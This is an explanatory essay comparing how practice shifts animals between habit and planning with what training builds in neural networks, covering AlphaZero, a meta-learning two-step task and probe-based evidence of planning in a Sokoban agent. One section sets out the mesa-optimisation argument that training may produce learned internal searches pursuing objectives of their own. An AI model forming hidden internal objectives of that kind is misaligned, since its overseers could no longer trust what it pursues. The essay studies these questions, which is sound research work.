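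Musial and colleagues cite evidence that people and rats rely more on model-based control early in a task and later shift towards successor representations. They suggest that people playing their game may also have begun by working out consequences one step at a time, then converted what they knew into longer-range predictions that took less computation to use. If so, practice would make people less responsive to new routes, and a standard devaluation test would not detect this change.

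Practice does not seem to make such predictions permanent. Kahn and colleagues analysed only the last 1,000 of the 1,500 trials, and recent cues were still changing people's expectations. After they accounted for how often each cue had recently appeared, a successor representation that kept learning fitted the data better than a fixed one on two of the three networks.

Researchers could test whether practice replaces search with stored predictions by giving people either 24 or several hundred learning trips before changing the rewards or the routes. If people come to rely on stored predictions, extra practice should make them worse at adjusting to new routes but not to new rewards. If they come to rely on cached values, it should make them worse at adjusting to both.

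## Whether training pushes artificial agents towards habit or planning

Long practice can turn a rat's lever pressing into a habit, but it can also make people better at planning. Either result could be a guide to what training does to an artificial neural network, depending on which effect of training we consider. Training might change the process that governs behaviour at a given moment, the abilities a system could still use in other circumstances, or the algorithm its connections carry out.

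An overtrained rat can still plan. It presses the lever out of habit in the familiar box, but an unexpected meal or a new box can restore goal-directed control. Lever training did not create this ability, because rats can plan before they ever see a lever. A neural network usually starts with random connection strengths, or weights, and cannot plan until training builds a way to do it. The same amount of practice could therefore make a rat stop planning but teach a network to plan.

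| Question | Test in an animal | Test in a network |
|---|---|---|
| What governs behaviour now? | Devalue the food, then test in extinction | Change the goal or the routes while the weights stay fixed |
| Which abilities remain available? | Silence a brain region or change the box | Allow more computation or remove part of the network |
| Which algorithm did training build? | Hard to test, because planning comes before the experiment | Look for internal plans and alter them |

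### Storing answers in advance

In direct optimisation, a system works out the best action after a situation arises. In amortised optimisation, training works out good responses beforehand and stores them in a policy. In symbols:

Direct: a* = argmax Q(s, a), over actions a, once s is known

Amortised: θ* = argmax (average reward of policy π_θ in the training situations), over weights θ

"Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. The direct method repeats its calculation for every new situation s. The amortised method does one long calculation to find the weights θ*, and the network then turns each situation into an action in a single step that takes little computation.

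Whether search or a trained network uses less computing overall depends on how many decisions the agent makes. Suppose that a search takes ten seconds per decision, a trained network takes a hundredth of a second, and training the network takes a million seconds. Training saves computing time only after about 100,000 decisions, so it is worthwhile for a task that comes up millions of times but not for one that comes up a few dozen times.

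Cached values and habit strengths are both stored answers of this kind. But an amortised policy is not necessarily a habit in the sense used for rats. If a network receives the animal's level of hunger as an input, training can store the rule "press when hungry, rest when full". The network would then stop pressing after a large meal without planning.

A search can also supply the answers that a network stores. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines a network that suggests moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by averaging many simulated continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search ended up favouring, by reducing this quantity:

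−Σ p(a) log π(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the search's effort that went to move a, and π(a) is the probability the network gave that move before the search. Suppose the search splits its effort 70 to 30 between two moves, and the network had given them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The quantity is then 0.79, and it falls to 0.61 if the network learns to match the search.

After enough training, the network can immediately choose good moves in positions that used to require a search. AlphaZero still searches, and the network's better suggestions let each search go further along promising lines, so storing answers has improved planning instead of replacing it. But AlphaZero's designers wrote the search into the program, so training could not remove it. The harder question is whether training builds a search when nobody has programmed one.

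### Why training might build a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known analysis of this question. It defines a mesa-optimiser as a learned system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The prefix comes from the Greek for "below", because the system sits below the training process that produced it. A system that gets good results without such a search does not qualify. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle effectively, but its human designer did the searching.

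Their main argument concerns variety. Training has to find responses that work in every situation the network will meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the situation at hand. They express this in a toy model, in which each situation receives a total optimisation effort of:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total training effort, roughly proportional to how long training lasts. N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network's own search contributes an amount x in each situation, and training a search that strong takes f(x) of the effort. The remaining effort, P − f(x), goes into stored answers and has to be divided among all N situations.

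Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best division of effort is then:

| Number of situations | Search effort in each | Stored effort in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

Greater variety shifts the best solution from stored answers to search. In this example, longer training on a fixed set of tasks makes stored answers contribute far more, as overtraining seems to do in some rats, but it does not weaken search. With 100 situations, a P of 2,500 is just enough to build a search of strength 50, leaving nothing for stored answers. Raising P to 100,000 leaves the search at 50 and raises the stored effort in each situation from zero to 975.

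Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes many questionable simplifications. The most doubtful is probably that every situation needs a completely different policy. Real situations overlap, and a stored rule such as "don't push a box into a corner" can help in thousands of puzzles. When rules carry over like this, stored answers are more useful than the formula implies. The model also describes the best division of effort for a given amount of training, but training may not find that division.

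A second argument concerns limited capacity. A network that memorises the way through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions has to store 1,000 bits, one for each turn. If a general path-finding procedure takes 600 bits, the procedure is more compact, even if the network only ever sees that one maze. In a maze with 300 junctions, the list of turns would take only 300 bits and would be more compact than the procedure. Training that favours compact solutions could therefore produce a search in the long maze and a memorised route in the short one.

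Other features of training make search less likely. A penalty on computing time favours networks that store answers worked out during training. Most training methods improve a network through small changes, and they may never reach a complete search procedure because a partial one may be useless. Memory makes search easier, because a network that can save intermediate results can spread a long calculation over several steps. Hubinger and colleagues offered all this as theory, and expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

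They also used the example of evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success and produced some whose brains plan in pursuit of their own goals. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, argues that another description of the brain deserves equal attention. In his view, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a built-in algorithm for learning about the world and planning, and other brain regions steer it during life with rewards and similar signals. He accepts that both descriptions can fit, since evolution searched for the design of the whole brain.

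If Byrnes is right, a rat in a lever experiment already has its planner, and the experimenter changes only what it learns and when it uses that knowledge, whereas training a network from random weights is more like evolution because it selects among algorithms. His comparison between brain regions rests on his own reading of neuroscience, but the latent-learning and devaluation results fit well with the narrower claim that rats can already plan when the experiment begins.

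### Model-based choices after model-free training

A network can learn to make choices that look planned even if a model-free method trains it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) showed this with a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from each step to the next and so serves as a memory. At each step, the network received its latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. A model-free algorithm adjusted the weights over many episodes of a task. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes, so anything it learned there had to be held in its activity.

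One of the tasks was a version of the two-step task in which the common transition happened 80% of the time. After a reward that followed a rare transition, the network tended to switch its first choice, as a model-based learner does. Networks from eight training runs behaved this way. In one of them, the prediction errors of a standard model-based method accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's own prediction errors, while those of a standard model-free method accounted for almost none.

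How a system learned is evidently a poor guide to how it chooses. The fast learning in the network's activity can also differ greatly from the slow learning that shaped its weights. In another task, the chances of reward were stable in some periods and fluctuated in others, and the network adjusted faster when they fluctuated. Its learning rates in this task were thousands of times the rate of 0.00005 used to update its weights.

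The result is weaker evidence that the network searches. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, kept the transition probabilities the same in every episode. One action led to state S2 with probability 0.75, and the other led to S3 with the same probability. Only the rewards changed, with either S2 or S3 giving a reward 90% of the time and the other state 10%.

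A network could do well there by storing a short rule, such as "after a reward in S2, choose the action that usually leads to S2". This rule picks the same action as a full calculation, without the arithmetic. After one reward in S2, the chance that S2 is the good state rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next visit to S2 has a 0.82 chance of reward and the next visit to S3 has a 0.18 chance. The action that usually leads to S2 is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66, and the other is worth 0.34.

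Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their result had other interpretations, and in 2018 they ruled out one model-free explanation by examining how choices depended on the previous five trials. Researchers could distinguish a stored rule from a calculation by swapping the two actions' destinations while keeping the network's weights frozen. A network with only the stored rule would start choosing the worse action. A network trained with changing destinations might instead have learned to track them, but that would be a more flexible stored procedure, not necessarily a search.

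The same difficulty affects tests of language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) described the two-step task to GPT-3 in words and concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, counts choices as model-based if they reflect the previous second-stage state and its reward, so choices made by the stored rule above would qualify. A language model's training data may also have included text about the task.

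*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines mechanism as well as behaviour in Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict human choices. It argues that the two-step task requires three components: gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate actions using the transition structure, and a memory that lasts from the first decision to the outcome. Asking whether a system has these components is better than scoring its choices. But Wang and colleagues' network suggests that the components need not be separate or built in by hand, since training produced one recurrent network that did all three jobs.

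Training on varied tasks does not produce every kind of flexibility. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, describe a game in which an agent either bets on an option without seeing the result or observes the result without earning anything. In some blocks, the game often randomly replaces the agent's bet with another. Observing is pointless if choices have no effect, much as pressing a lever is pointless if food arrives regardless. Networks trained only for reward failed to adapt to how much control they had, but those that also learned to predict their own control succeeded and behaved similarly to people.

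### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that model-free training can produce a planner. The agent in the study plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each puzzle has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make a puzzle impossible to finish.

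The agent was a recurrent network with three layers, each arranged as a grid that matched the board. It ran three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before every move. It trained on 250 million moves without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

Bush and colleagues required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 activity values at that square in one layer, but did far better than a similar probe given the square's contents.

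Together, the predictions for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, which gave it fifteen extra ticks. In some examples the agent seemed to begin with a short route, find that it was blocked and switch to a longer one.

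These patterns could accompany the agent's decisions without causing them, so the researchers altered the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, then added activity matching the probes' label for "never" along the short route and their label for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added activity of similar strength based on random probes.

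| Intervention | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Change the agent's own route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Change the agent's own route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Change a box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Change a box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Change a box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 puzzles, though these were 25 designs, each in eight orientations. The success rates are strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is less complete, because it consists mainly of selected examples. An agent might also use learned local rules to extend and repair routes, without comparing the value of whole plans. Whether that counts as search depends on the definition, but it is very different from a fixed reaction to the board.

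The agent also adapted its plans in examples where walls appeared or disappeared. This is the study's closest equivalent to a transition revaluation, since the routes changed while the weights did not. Unlike people in the revaluation experiments, the agent could see the change and did not have to connect it with anything it had learned elsewhere.

To see when planning developed, the researchers examined the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. The more accurately the probes decoded its plans, the more additional puzzles it solved when given five steps to think. Both measures could have risen because the agent was improving in general, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. Still, training in this case moved the agent towards planning. The comparison does not cover the remaining 200 million moves, when the agent might have come to rely more on stored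 responses.

The Sokoban experiment had the features that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search. The puzzles vary, a wrong move can make a puzzle unsolvable, and the network had memory and several ticks of computation for each move. Its layers also matched the layout of the board, which probably made routes easier to represent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and in the same type of network playing a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

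### Training that produces both

Training can also build a planner and a habit side by side. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained two recurrent networks together. Both had the same structure and received the same inputs. One produced a default policy, π₀, and the other revised it to give the policy the agent followed, π. Training maximised:

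E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) measures how far the final policy departs from it, and λ sets the strength of both penalties. The researchers measured this departure as an amount of information. If the default policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, always going left departs from it by 0.15 bits and always going right by 3.3 bits.

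The agent learned to navigate to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, with one goal appearing more often. The default network came to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the other network, the agent headed for the frequent goal every time. With both networks working, it could reach either goal. Training had put the common behaviour into the simple default network and the rest into the other network, which could override it, although neither began with an assigned role.

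Sandbrink and Summerfield report that in the two-step task, the final policy produced the model-based pattern, while the default policy produced the model-free one. Changing the penalty weights altered those patterns, so whether such an agent looks like a planner can depend on how its designers set those weights.

Pressure for compact solutions can favour either habit or planning, depending on which is shorter to describe for the task. For Moskovitz and colleagues, it produces a habit when one goal is common, because "go to the usual place" takes less information than a rule for following cues. In the maze argument of Hubinger and colleagues, it can produce a search, because a memorised route through a thousand junctions takes longer to describe than a search procedure.

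Removing a network is also more like the brain lesions that made rats insensitive to devaluation than like devaluing a reward. The intact agent's response to the cue is closer to a devaluation test, but the agent had practised following both cues. A stricter test would train the agent to collect several kinds of item, with an input showing the current value of each, and then present a combination of values it had not encountered in training. An agent that kept collecting a worthless item would meet the definition of habit used for rats.

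### Written reasoning

Language models can also search in text, by writing out intermediate steps and reading them before answering. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and that corrects its own mistakes as it reasons. In DeepSeek-R1, training produced deliberation, though written corrections do not prove that the network searches internally.

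Whether further training lengthens or shortens such reasoning should depend on how heavily its length is penalised. As an invented example, suppose a model gets half its answers right if it responds at once and 90% if it first writes 1,000 words. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each word written deducts 0.0002 points. Reasoning then earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an immediate answer, so training should favour reasoning.

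After long practice on similar problems, the model might get 80% right without reasoning. Answering immediately would then earn a reward of 0.8, while reasoning would still earn 0.7, so training should shorten the reasoning or remove it. Without a penalty for length, reasoning would earn 0.9 and remain the better choice however long the practice continued, unless immediate answers became just as accurate. The same trade-off could turn a rat's planning into habit, but the developer sets the penalty for the model.

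Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. If they use only the final answers, the second model has to learn a direct mapping from questions to answers. If they include the written steps, it can learn to reproduce the procedure. Familiar questions might not show which of these the model has learned. Problems that need a new combination of steps, or more steps than the training examples, would be better tests.

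Sandbrink and Summerfield draw a stronger conclusion from language models. They argue that "habit-based" fine-tuning can enable a network with broad knowledge to solve new reasoning, mathematics and coding problems without explicit simulation in a model of the world. The success of these models shows that designers need not program a search, but the trained network may still perform one. The Sokoban agent had no programmed search either, yet altering its internal plans changed what it did.

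### Where the comparison with animals fails

Animal experiments differ most from the training of artificial agents in their starting point. A lever-pressing experiment begins with an animal that can already plan and measures whether practice changes its use of that ability. Even if overtraining always produced habits in rats, this would not tell us which algorithm training builds in a network that starts with random weights. The closer comparison is with a network that has already learned to plan and then trains for a long time on one narrow task.

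Such a network might lose more of its planning ability than a rat does. Rats have partly separate circuits for goal-directed action and habit, and silencing the infralimbic cortex can restore goal-directed control. In an ordinary network, later training changes the same weights that earlier training set, so stored responses could overwrite the planner. But if the planner already solves the narrow task perfectly, reward would do little to change it. Whether the planner survives may then depend on other parts of training, such as penalties on large weights, whose effects an experiment would have to measure.

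Another difference is that a rat loses time when it stops to consider its options, whereas the Sokoban agent runs three ticks before every move whether it plans or not, so it saves nothing by storing the answer. This removes the main reason for habit in the two-controller models. However, a fixed amount of computation can also favour stored answers, because a search that needs ten ticks won't fit into three. It could therefore push training towards either habit or planning.

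Variety in training may matter more than whether the learner is an animal. Rats usually remain goal-directed when two actions earn different foods, and people who practised the changing two-step task became more model-based. In a 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe similar evidence from a more demanding game. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, trying to get four in a row. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, far too many to memorise.

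Researchers fitted players' moves with a model that scores positions by their features and searches ahead from the most promising ones. Expert players searched further ahead than novices and overlooked fewer features. Search depth was estimated with the model rather than observed directly, but the result suggests that experience can improve stored knowledge and deepen planning at the same time, as it does in AlphaZero. That is hard to explain if practice generally replaces planning with habit.

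The evidence from chess is less clear. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that Adriaan de Groot asked chess players in the 1940s to describe their thoughts and found no difference between the accounts of stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. An analysis of 12.5 million online games later found that players spent more time on positions where searching further would improve their move, and that stronger players did this more. Part of expertise may therefore be knowing when a stored answer is good enough.

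Researchers could put these differences to the test with the Sokoban agent. After it has learned to plan, they could continue training some copies on a single puzzle and others on new puzzles. They could also let the agent choose how many ticks to use and charge some copies for each one. The arguments above suggest these results:

| Further training | Ticks are free | Ticks are costly |
|---|---|---|
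| One puzzle | Stored moves may develop, with little pressure to remove the planner | Stored moves should take over |
| Many new puzzles | Planning should improve or persist | Planning should become shorter and rely more on stored estimates |

They could then freeze the weights, put a wall across the practised route and see what each copy does. If a copy walked into the wall but found a way round after five extra steps of thinking, it would have kept its planner while acting out of habit, much as Bouton's rats did. If extra time made no difference and the probes detected no new route, the planner would probably be gone.
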